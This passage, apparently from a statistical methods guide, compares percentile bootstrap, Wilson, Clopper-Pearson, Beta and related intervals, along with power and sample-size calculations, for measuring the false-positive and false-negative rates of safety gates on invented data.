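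A team can adapt this to an interval and a release criterion. In the 5-of-45 case, the gate meets the 20% criterion if at least 97.5% of resamples have 9 or fewer misses. In a typical run of 2,000 resamples, 97.6% do, which is less than one standard error from the cut-off, so the analyst should draw more resamples. If the gate had missed only 2 of the 45 items, hardly any resamples would have more than 9 misses, and a few hundred would be enough to decide.

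Davidson and MacKinnon also explain why a common seed is a poor substitute for enough resamples. The result of a test has two independent sources of randomness, the data and the simulation, and only the data should matter. Everyone could remove the simulation's randomness by using the same generator and seed for all bootstrap work, but nobody would accept that constraint. The alternative is to use enough resamples that the simulation's randomness is too small to affect the decision.

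### Randomness in the system being tested

The bootstrap seed controls only which items the analyst draws, so fixing it does not make a chatbot's replies repeatable. Other seeds may control the model under test, the judge that scores it, or the training run that produced either.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) uses both kinds of seed. Its experiments run several times with different seeds, and its bootstrap then resamples the best result of each run 10,000 times with a seed of 42. Because the bootstrap draws from these best results rather than from individual trials within the runs, the intervals describe how much results vary between runs.

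*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Both affect a gate's decisions. A chatbot version may average a toxicity of 0.049 in one run of the test and 0.051 in the next, so a gate with a limit of 0.05 would pass it the first time and block it the second.

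If the gate ran once on each item, with fresh randomness each time, the recorded decisions already include some of the gate's run-to-run variation. Resampling the items then captures both that variation and the variation from sampling the items. It can't capture randomness that all the items share. For example, a second training run might have produced a slightly stricter toxicity scorer, but if the study scored every item with the scorer from one run, the bootstrap interval leaves out the variation between training runs.

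*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* shows how much an interval can widen when the analysis resamples training seeds as well as households. Its models were trained with five seeds, and in one comparison the estimated effect was 0.0037. Averaging over the training seeds and then resampling only households gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports the result as null. A gate team could likewise score its items with several versions of a judge and resample judges as well as items. With a single judge, the interval applies only to the gate with that judge.

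### Repeating every choice that the data made

The steps so far assume that the gate's rule was chosen before anyone looked at the items. If the team used the items to choose the rule, it has to choose the rule again on each resample.

Suppose the team at the training and alignment stage hadn't registered a toxicity limit. It tries 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 on its 50 items and keeps the limit with the lowest sum of FP and FN rates. The sums are 21.0%, 21.9% and 32.4%, so it chooses 0.04. Resampling the items with the limit fixed at 0.04 would ignore the uncertainty in that choice, because 0.04 has the lowest sum in only about half of the resamples. To include this uncertainty, the script should calculate all three sums in each resample, choose the limit with the lowest sum, and save that limit's error rates.

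Dooskin applies part of this idea. The judge in that study is a panel of 16 to 20 votes from one language model. It names a winner only if the margin between the two sides is at least 60% of the votes, and otherwise abstains. On 330 A/B tests it named a winner for 49%, and its kappa on those was 0.294, with an interval from 0.112 to 0.470. To compute the interval, Dooskin drew 330 tests from the full set 10,000 times, with a seed of 42, and reapplied the margin rule in each resample. Dooskin says that drawing only from the tests on which the judge had named a winner understates the interval, but doesn't report by how much.

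The difference should be tiny here. Resampling doesn't change a test's vote margin, so a test that passed the rule once passes it in every resample. Reapplying the rule only lets the number of judged tests vary, between about 144 and 180, which widens the interval by less than 1%. Reapplying it would matter more if the rule depended on the other tests, for example by keeping the half with the largest margins.

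The choice of the 60% margin probably matters more. Dooskin singled out this rule from four because, on the tests with a statistically significant A/B result, it was the only one whose interval (0.025 to 0.555) excluded zero. The resamples didn't repeat that choice, so the interval doesn't account for it, and a slightly wider interval could include zero. Dooskin acknowledges the possible selection effect and labels the result exploratory.

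Efron's original paper contains the full procedure, applied to error rates. He took observations from two groups, fitted a rule to separate them, and counted the rule's errors on the same observations. Such a count is usually too low. To estimate this optimism, he fitted a new rule to each resample, counted its errors on both the resample and the original data, which stood in for the population, and averaged the difference between the two counts.

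In his simulations with 10 observations per group, the apparent error rate was 6.2 percentage points too low on average, and the bootstrap's average estimate of this gap was 5.7 points. A team that chose its toxicity limit on the same items it used to measure error rates could use the bootstrap to estimate how much too low those rates are, though testing the limit on new items is more convincing.

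In some resamples of the invented data, the reviewers' kappa would fall below Catapang's floor of 0.6, but a script can't have the reviewers discuss and relabel the items each time. The interval therefore treats their final labels as fixed.

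## When does the bootstrap interval fail, and what should replace it?

The gate blocked all 15 risky items at the deployment stage of the invented data set, so the percentile interval for the FN rate runs from 0% to 0%, even though a gate that sometimes misses risky items could also block all 15.

### No errors observed

A gate with a true FN rate of θ blocks all of *n* independent risky items with probability (1 − θ)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of θ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

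upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 items the bound is 18.1%, so the deployment gate could be missing nearly one risky item in five. A common shortcut is the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 15 items the rule gives a rough estimate of 20%. For 520 test prompts without a harmful reply, it gives 0.58%, close to the exact 0.57%.

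A gate that misses some items will often show no misses in a small study. If its true FN rate is 5%, the chance of no misses in 15 items is 0.95^15, or 46%. The percentile interval is then [0, 0], which excludes the true rate, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can't exceed 54%. An exact calculation gives 53%.

Zero-width bootstrap intervals also occur in real tests, as Bowyer and colleagues found when they calculated intervals for language models on 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call such intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases the study didn't happen to include.

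The exact bound requires the analyst to fix the number of items beforehand, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) specifies when it applies the bound to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. A team that keeps adding items and stops before seeing an error needs a different method. The items must also be independent, and texts by one author may not be.

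### Intervals built on the binomial distribution

An error rate on independent items is a binomial proportion, and there are much older intervals that work better for it than the percentile bootstrap. In the formulas below, *x* is the number of errors among *n* items, p = x/n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The textbook interval, often called the Wald interval, relies on a normal approximation:

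p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Like the bootstrap interval, the Wald interval has zero width when no errors are observed. With 1 error in 15, the 95% Wald interval runs from −6% to 19%, even though an error rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of from p. Solving for θ gives

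[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the error rate after adding about four items to the sample, half of them errors. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies this by adding two errors and two correct decisions, then applying the Wald formula.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end L and upper end U solve

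Pr(x or more errors | L) = 2.5%

Pr(x or fewer errors | U) = 2.5%

Its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate and sample size, and usually more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

The Beta interval is Bayesian. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Observing x errors in n cases updates that prior to a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

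In R, `prop.test(5, 45, correct = FALSE)` returns the Wilson interval, `binom.test(5, 45)` the Clopper-Pearson interval and `qbeta(c(0.025, 0.975), 6, 41)` the Beta interval. For three of the invented FN rates the methods give:

| Method | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 40.0% | 2.2% to 20.0% |
| Wald | 0.0% to 0.0% | −0.2% to 40.2% | 1.9% to 20.3% |
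| Wilson | 0.0% to 20.4% | 7.0% to 45.2% | 4.8% to 23.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0% to 21.8% | 4.3% to 48.1% | 3.7% to 24.1% |
| Beta | 0.2% to 20.6% | 7.3% to 45.6% | 4.9% to 23.6% |

The Clopper-Pearson upper end for 0 of 15 is 21.8% rather than 18.1% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side. The Beta interval always excludes zero, even when no errors were observed, so a lower end above zero is not evidence that the gate has missed anything.

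For 5 of 45, the last three methods place both ends of the interval higher than the bootstrap does. The bootstrap measures how much results vary at the observed rate of 11.1%, but they would vary more if the true rate were, say, 22.2%. A gate with that true rate would miss 5 or fewer of 45 items in 4.6% of studies, which is often enough that a 95% interval should include 22.2%. The percentile interval stops at 20.0%.

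The choice of interval can change a release decision. If the upper end of the interval must not exceed 20%, a gate with 5 misses in 45 can pass under the percentile bootstrap but fails under the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

With 15 risky items, the percentile interval's exact coverage is 53% if the true FN rate is 5% and 78% if it is 10%. Coverage is 96% and 94% for the Wilson interval, and 99% in both cases for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

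Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods across a wider range of cases. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Both the Wald and the bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Both were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

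This test favours the Beta interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When the researchers drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the Wald interval. For gates, the test probably makes the bootstrap look too good, because it averages over all success rates, while a useful gate has error rates near zero, where the bootstrap does worst.

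Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, covered that region in simulations of classifiers with true success rates from 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250 relevant items. Each bootstrap used 2,000 resamples, as in Catapang's protocol. At a success rate of 95%, equivalent to an FN rate of 5%, the percentile interval contained the true rate for 66% of samples with 20 items and 38% of samples with 10. At that rate, 36% of 20-item samples and 60% of 10-item samples contain no errors, so error-free samples account for nearly all of the intervals that miss the true rate.

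When the percentile interval missed the true success rate, the whole interval was usually too high. For a gate, this puts the upper end of the FN interval too low, so the gate looks safer than it is. In the same simulations, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 items and a success rate of 95%. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default for independent items and considers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable alternatives.

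Other work also finds that the Wald interval performs poorly. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents that attempt each task three times, as is typical in tests of agents that operate a phone or computer. On most tasks, the agents nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The Wald interval covered the true success rate only 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval covered it about 95% of the time. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) recommends an adjusted Wilson interval, especially for small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 1.

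### Two repairs to the bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval keeps the resampled rates but reads off different percentiles. Its steps are:

1. Draw the resamples and calculate the rate in each, as for the percentile interval.
2. Find the share of resampled rates at or below the observed rate, and convert it to a point on the standard normal curve, z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share). This is the bias correction, which is zero if the share is one half.
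3. Leave out each item in turn and recalculate the rate from the others. Let *d* be the average of these leave-one-out rates minus each one. The acceleration, which corrects for skewness, is a = Σd³ / [6(Σd²)^(3/2)].
4. Instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, take those given by Φ[z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))], with z = −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper.

Step 2 follows Efron's formula in *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* (2013), and step 3 follows *Moderating the Mediation Bootstrap for Causal Inference* (2024). For 5 misses in 45, z₀ is 0.295 and *a* is 0.061. The adjusted percentiles are the 11.2th and 99.8th, and with unlimited resamples the interval runs from 6.7% to 26.7%.

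Anglin describes the bias correction as depending on the share of resamples *below* the observed value, which excludes ties. Excluding them makes a negligible difference for a finely graded statistic, such as a mean response time, but it matters for 5 misses in 45, where 19% of the resamples contain exactly 5 misses. In that case z₀ changes to −0.176, and the interval becomes 2.2% to 20.0%, the same as the percentile interval. A team that registers "BCa" for an error rate therefore also needs to register how it counts ties.

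BCa doesn't help with 0 of 15 either. Every resampled rate equals the observed one, so z₀ is infinite and *a* is zero divided by zero. In Anglin's simulations, BCa did better than the percentile interval, but its coverage was still unreliable with fewer than about 50 items at a 90% success rate and fewer than about 75 at a 95% success rate.

Anglin's own, simpler proposal is to add one invented error and one invented correct decision to the data and then bootstrap as usual. For the pooled FN rate, adding one miss and one correct block to the 45 risky items makes 47 items with 6 misses, and each resample draws 47 items from these. The percentile interval then runs from 2 in 47 to 11 in 47, or 4.3% to 23.4%, close to the Wilson interval. The team still reports the rate as 5 in 45, since the invented items are used only for the interval. Anglin found acceptable coverage at every sample size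 and success rate tested, with narrower intervals than BCa. Adding two of each tended to overcorrect.

With 0 false negatives in 15 cases, the pseudo-count interval runs from 0% to 17.6%. Its coverage at true FN rates of 5% and 10% matches that of the Wilson interval, but its upper end is below even the one-sided exact bound of 18.1%. When no false negatives are observed, the exact bound is safer and easier to calculate.

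### Items that are not independent

All these intervals assume that the items' results are independent. Suppose the 45 risky items are 15 base models, each submitted in three slightly different versions. If a base model has a fault that the gate can't detect, the gate will probably pass all three versions, so we learn little more from testing all three than from testing one. Retries of the same request have the same problem.

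Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which for groups of equal size *m* is about

1 + ICC × (m − 1)

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If the ICC is 0.5, groups of three have a design effect of 2, and the 45 items are worth 22.5 independent ones. Putting 22.5 into the Wilson formula widens the interval from 4.8%–23.5% to 3.5%–30.1%. Anglin also corrects for the small number of groups. With 15 groups this reduces the effective sample to 18.8 items, and the interval becomes 3.2% to 32.2%.

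The bootstrap can account for groups without a formula. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups with replacement and keeps all the items in each, so here it would draw 15 times from the 15 base models. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the items within each chosen group. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling at both levels gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those calculated by treating every conversation as independent.

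Ignoring the groups can make coverage far too low. Anglin simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, with an average success rate of 90% and an ICC of about 0.1. The ordinary Agresti-Coull interval, which works well for independent items, covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, a pseudo-count cluster bootstrap reached 92% coverage and a pseudo-count hierarchical bootstrap reached 95%. When each person wrote only about three texts, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary, and Anglin prefers the cluster bootstrap in that case.

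D'Oro and colleagues found an even larger effect in a benchmark with several levels. Agents attempt each task repeatedly, each task appears in several configurations that vary details such as data or screen colours, and the tasks belong to 15 mobile apps. In simulations based on this benchmark, a bootstrap that redrew only the attempts gave 17% coverage. Redrawing the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also redrawing the tasks raised it to 95%. The researchers keep the apps fixed because they chose those 15 deliberately and want results only for them. A gate team can likewise resample whatever a repeat of the study would draw anew, such as base models, and fix the rest, such as the pipeline's stages.

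The bootstrap needs individual results, and sometimes those records no longer exist. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had kept only overall rates for some sets of 670 replies to 52 prompts, so it calculated a Wilson interval with a sample size of 52 instead of 670. This is a sensible fallback because it treats all the replies to one prompt as a single piece of evidence.

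### Too few groups

A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. With three groups, there are only ten different resamples, however many times the computer draws, and on average one draw in nine is a single group repeated three times.

With five groups, the interval depends heavily on how the errors are distributed among them. In the training and alignment stage, the gate passed 2 of 15 risky items. If those items were three versions each of five base models, the cluster bootstrap would give an interval of 0% to 40.0% when both misses came from one base model, and 0% to 26.7% when they came from two. The second interval is narrower than the 0% to 33.3% obtained by ignoring the groups. It is not credible, because it implies that versions of the same model are less alike than unrelated items, which two misses can't establish.

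Rare events can make the bootstrap unreliable even with more groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items with 84 replies to each. For one effect on how often models complied with harmful requests, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025, but the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. A few resamples contained almost no harmful replies, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result and notes that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. A cautious reader might still want more than 20 items before relying on that result.

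The choice of unit matters most when there are no errors. *BioFirewall* refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 1.03% on the rate of wrongful refusals if the plans are independent. But the plans came from only three templates, with 280 from the same one. Treating each template as one unit raises the bound to 63.2%. The paper reports both figures and makes no guarantee for deployment. It also uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for groups in which every decision was correct, because a bootstrap would return a zero-width interval.

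*BioFirewall* reports a cluster bootstrap with 2,000 resamples for its sequence classifier. The classifier missed 37 of 100 risky items, an FN rate of 37.0% with an interval from 2.3% to 55.0%. The test's 200 items, safe and risky together, fall into 143 clusters of similar sequences. A Wilson interval, which treats the 100 risky items as independent, runs from 28.2% to 46.8%, about a third as wide.

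Clustering may not explain all of the difference. The paper sets the classifier's threshold by allowing at most one false positive among the 100 safe items, so the threshold depends on very few of them. In a related comparison, the paper recalculates the threshold in each resample. If it did so here, a resample that left out a high-scoring safe item could lower the threshold and let the classifier catch many more risky items. At a looser threshold, with 12 false positives, the classifier caught all 100 risky items. Adding more risky items wouldn't remove this uncertainty. On a larger test with 482 risky items and 362 safe ones, the true-positive rate was 0.72 and the interval still ran from 0.43 to 0.89.

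### Where the bootstrap is still useful

The bootstrap is weak for single error rates, but it is still worth keeping because it also handles statistics that have no simple formula. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that even BCa requires only that the analyst can calculate the statistic on each resample, whereas some alternatives also need a formula for its standard error.

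One such statistic is the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of blocked items that are risky) and recall (the share of risky items that the gate blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical example, the gates correctly blocked 40 risky items, wrongly blocked 8 safe ones and missed 5 risky ones, so F1 is 0.86. F1 isn't a binomial proportion, so the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas don't apply to it.

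The plain percentile bootstrap is also too optimistic for F1. In Anglin's simulations with 30 to 100 items, 10% of them positive, the percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one invented item to each of the four cells of the table (correct blocks, false positives, false negatives and correct passes) brought coverage to about 95% in almost every case. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap covered F1 too rarely. Their Bayesian alternative also adds one to each of the four counts, so the two remedies are closely related.

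The bootstrap also works well for differences between two gates, or between two thresholds of one gate, if the analyst resamples whole items, but small samples remain a problem. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of two models answering the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage when there were few questions. If two gates make identical decisions on all 15 risky items, every resampled difference is zero, so the interval again has zero width. The exact bound still applies to the disagreement rate. With no disagreements in 15 items, the gates could still disagree on up to 18.1% of risky items.

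A team following Catapang's protocol can keep its 2,000 resamples for these comparisons and register a binomial interval for each plain error rate. The choices then look like this:

| Case | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| No errors among *n* independent items | Exact upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
| One error rate, independent items | Wilson or Agresti-Coull; Clopper-Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% |
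| One error rate, with a probability statement about the true rate | Beta, with the prior stated |
| Items in many small groups, about three items each | Pseudo-count cluster bootstrap, or Wilson with the effective sample size |
| Items in larger groups | Wilson or Agresti-Coull with the effective sample size, corrected for the number of groups; or a pseudo-count hierarchical bootstrap |
| Only a handful of groups | Binomial interval with groups as the units, beside the one for items |
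| F1 | Bootstrap with one invented item added to each cell |
| Difference between gates on the same items | Bootstrap of whole items, with the number of disagreements reported |

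## How many items does it take to tell an error rate from its null value?

The invented gates blocked 7.6% of safe items and passed 11.1% of risky ones, slightly more than Catapang's example null rates of 5% and 10%. Gates with true rates of 5% and 10% would often give results like these. To tell whether a gate is worse than its null rates, a team needs enough safe items to test the FP rate and enough risky items to test the FN rate.

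### The exact test and its power

In a one-sided exact binomial test, the team sets a cut-off in advance and rejects the null rate if the number of errors reaches it. With 150 safe items and a null FP rate of 5%, the steps are:

1. Assume that the true rate is 5% and calculate the binomial probability of each possible number of false positives.
2. Find the smallest count whose probability of being reached or exceeded is at most 5%. The probability of 12 or more false positives is 7.4%, and that of 13 or more is 3.9%, so the cut-off is 13.
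3. Choose an alternative, such as 10%, and calculate the probability of 13 or more false positives at that rate. This probability is the power, here 75%.

In R, `1 - pbinom(12, 150, 0.05)` returns the 3.9% and `1 - pbinom(12, 150, 0.10)` returns the 75%. One study in four would therefore fail to detect a gate that blocks twice as many safe items as it should.

The test gives the same answer as a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. With 13 false positives in 150, the 95% lower bound on the FP rate is about 5.2%, which excludes 5%, but with 12 the bound falls to about 4.7% and 5% is no longer excluded. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) suggests showing investigators the interval at the cut-off, because it makes the purpose of a trial clear.

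A two-sided test also tests for rates below the null, so it allows only a 2.5% chance of false rejection on each side. This raises the upper cut-off from 13 to 14 and lowers the power against an FP rate of 10% from 75% to 65%. Checking whether an ordinary 95% interval contains the null rate is also a two-sided test. Catapang sets the significance level at 5% without saying whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, so a team should register its choice.

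For planning, a normal approximation gives the number of items directly:

n = {[z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

Here p₀ is the null rate and p₁ is the alternative. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. The formula gives about 150 safe items to tell an FP rate of 10% from 5%, and about 69 risky items to tell an FN rate of 20% from 10%. For a two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which studies how often automated judges change their verdicts, calculates that a two-sided test needs about 185 items to tell 10% from 5%.

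The approximation slightly underestimates the number of items needed. A'Hern calculated exact sample sizes for early cancer trials, which pose the same statistical problem. For 80% power, A'Hern's tables give 169 items to tell 10% from 5%, with a cut-off of 14, and 78 items to tell 20% from 10%, with a cut-off of 13. For 90% power, the numbers rise to 233 and 109.

### Why one more item can reduce the power

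A larger sample can have less power than a smaller one. Suppose a team tests a null FN rate of 10% against a true rate of 20%. With 14 risky items, the cut-off is 4 misses and the power is 30%. With 15 items, the cut-off rises to 5 misses and the power falls to 16%.

This happens because errors come in whole numbers. A gate at the null rate misses 4 or more of 14 items with probability 4.4%, which is within the test's 5% level. With 15 items that probability rises to 5.6%, so the team has to raise the cut-off to 5, where the probability is only 1.3%. The test is then much stricter than the 5% level requires, and it loses power. Power recovers as the sample grows, until the cut-off moves again, so a graph of power against sample size has a sawtooth shape.

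SAS illustrates this sawtooth with an airline that expects a new schedule to cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%. The exact test first reaches 80% power at 119 flights, drops to 76% at 122, and stays above 80% only from 130 flights onwards. The cut-offs don't depend on the true rate, so a team can find the sample sizes at the peaks without knowing it. SAS refers readers to Chernick and Liu (2002) for more on the sawtooth.

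In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) planned a gate for a program that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. Because power can fall as items are added, Bayizere required 80% power at the chosen sample size and at each of the next nine. Applied to the one-sided test of an FP rate of 10% against 5%, this rule raises the requirement from 169 safe items to 191, because power falls back to 75% at 172 items. The rule is sensible for a gate study because the study will rarely end with exactly the planned number of safe items.

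### Do 150 items and 40 incidents give 80% power?

Catapang states that 150 pre-release items and 40 runtime incidents give 80% power "assuming moderate effect sizes", even after accounting for stratification and multiple comparisons. The protocol gives example null rates but no alternative rates, and power can't be calculated without them. The table shows the power these sample sizes would give if the true rates were twice the null rates, using a one-sided exact test at the 5% level and the invented mix of safe and risky items.

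| Comparison | Items | Cut-off | Power | True rate needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP 10% against 5%, if all 150 items were safe | 150 | 13 | 75% | 10.5% |
| FP 10% against 5%, all stages | 105 | 10 | 61% | 11.7% |
| FP 10% against 5%, one stage | 35 | 5 | 27% | 18.5% |
| FN 20% against 10%, all stages | 45 | 9 | 56% | 24.3% |
| FN 20% against 10%, one stage | 15 | 5 | 16% | 40.8% |
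| FN 20% against 10%, runtime incidents | 40 | 8 | 56% | 24.5% |

None of these comparisons reaches 80% power. Power is lowest for the FN rate at a single stage, one of the protocol's primary endpoints. If a gate passed one risky item in five, about five studies in six would fail to reject the null rate. The gate would have to pass about two in five for a study to have an 80% chance of rejecting the null rate.

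Changing the mix to 75 safe and 75 risky items raises the power for the overall FN rate from 56% to 76% but lowers the power for the overall FP rate from 61% to 48%. Detecting a doubling of either rate with 80% power takes at least 169 safe and 78 risky items, or 247 in all, before the team divides them among stages.

Part of the claim holds if "moderate" means a medium effect by Jacob Cohen's convention, which is a Cohen's h of 0.5. Statisticians often use h, defined as 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₀, to measure the difference between two proportions. From the null rates, an h of 0.5 corresponds to an FP rate of about 21% or an FN rate of about 29%. Against those alternatives, the power is above 90% for both overall rates and 89% for the FP rate at one stage, but only 46% for the FN rate at one stage. Few teams would be content with a study that reliably detects a high FN rate only when the gate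 passes nearly three in ten risky items.

The 40 incidents are somewhat more informative, provided that all of them are risky. In A'Hern's tables, 40 is the smallest sample that can distinguish an FN rate of 25% from 10% with 80% power. But Catapang also divides the incidents into high, medium and low severity. An equal split would leave about 13 in each group, enough only to distinguish 40% from 10%, so a team that cares most about severe incidents would learn very little about them.

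A report can state its effect size in one sentence. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which tests an added safety layer for chatbots, sets its smallest clinically meaningful effect at h = 0.20 and calculates from it that each model needs at least 197 conversations containing risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the company would keep a gate with an FN rate of 15% but rebuild one with 20%, 20% is the alternative to plan for.

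### Failing to reject a null rate

The invented gates produced 8 false positives among the 105 safe items, below the cut-off of 10, and missed 5 of the 45 risky items, below the cut-off of 9. The tests therefore reject neither null rate, but this does not show that the gates meet a 5% limit on false positives and a 10% limit on false negatives. For example, the Wilson interval for the false-negative rate includes 20%, twice the limit.

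If failing to reject an FN rate of 10% counted as a pass, a team could guarantee a pass by testing only one risky item. A gate with that FN rate misses a single item with probability 10%, which is above the test's 5% significance level, so the test can't reject the rate even if the gate misses the item.

The same error is common in science. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) discusses replication projects that declared success when neither the original study nor its repeat found a significant effect. It points out that researchers can almost always succeed in this way if their samples are small enough. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but not for it.

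*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends using an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. The team first decides how large a difference would matter in practice, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size. For an error rate, the test usually needs to rule out differences in only one direction, because it is not a problem if a gate misses fewer items than its limit permits.

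### Showing that a rate is below a limit

The reverse design takes "the FN rate is at least 10%" as the null hypothesis. The team can claim that the rate is below 10% only if the data reject that hypothesis, or equivalently, if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 10%. A small sample now counts against the gate rather than in its favour. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems in companies, similarly judges each requirement at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

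If the gate misses none of them, 29 risky items are enough to show that its miss rate is below 10%, since a gate with a 10% miss rate would catch all 29 with probability 0.9^29, just under 5%. A 5% limit takes 59 items. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which audits changes made inside language models, reports an upper bound of 5.03% for 58 items without an error and 4.95% for 59.

However, a study that allows no errors will fail many good gates. The table shows how often a gate would pass if its true FN rate were 5% or 1%, both below the 10% limit.

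| Risky items | Misses allowed | Gate with a true FN rate of 5% passes | Gate with a true FN rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |
| 179 | 11 | 80% | over 99% |

The last row comes from A'Hern's table for success rates of 90% and 95%, with the roles of success and failure swapped. The invented data set has 45 risky items, one short of the second row, so its gates would have had to catch all 45. Even with a true FN rate of 5%, they would do that in only one study out of ten.

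The assumed true rate therefore matters as much as the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing safety-related AI systems, assumes a true failure rate of about half the limit when calculating the number of tests. For a 5% limit on the FP rate, that is a true rate of 2.5%, and the normal approximation gives 384 safe items for 80% power.

Bayizere shows how much the required sample size depends on the assumed true rate. The medical program has to recognise more than 91% of critical messages, which means missing fewer than 9%. The test needs 1,535 critical messages if the true recognition rate is 93%, 365 if it is 95%, and 145 if it is 97%. Bayizere uses two-sided intervals, which require more messages than one-sided ones would. A team that doesn't know its gate's true rate should report the sample size for several assumed rates, as Bayizere does.

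Showing that a rate is low can take far fewer items than showing that one system is better than another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to exclude a harm rate of 1%. Detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model, in a one-sided test with 80% power. Showing that a rate is below a very low limit can take many more items, such as Pollanen's 221,000 unacceptable candidates.

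### Many rates at once

Catapang's protocol lists two metrics at each of four stages, and each metric has an FP rate and an FN rate, for a total of 16 intervals. If the intervals were independent and each had exactly 95% coverage, the chance that at least one missed its true rate would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. With the same coverage, an average of 0.8 of the 16 would miss, whether or not they were independent.

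The same problem affects tests. If all 16 null rates were true, a team that tested each at the 5% level would have a good chance of rejecting at least one by accident. If it then reported only that one, readers would think it had found a faulty gate.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 16 tests, each gets a level of 0.31%, which keeps the chance of any false rejection below 5%. But for the 45 risky items, this raises the cut-off from 9 misses to 12 and lowers the power against an FN rate of 20% from 56% to 17%.

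Catapang's protocol instead requires a summary adjusted by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false rejections among all rejections). The analyst sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5% / M, and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest of 16 p-values are 0.2%, 0.9%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 3.0%, and the rest are above 5%. The limits for the first five are 0.31%, 0.63%, 0.94%, 1.25% and 1.56%. The fourth p-value is the last one below its limit, so the procedure rejects the first four null rates, including the second, even though its p-value is above its limit. Bonferroni would reject only the first.

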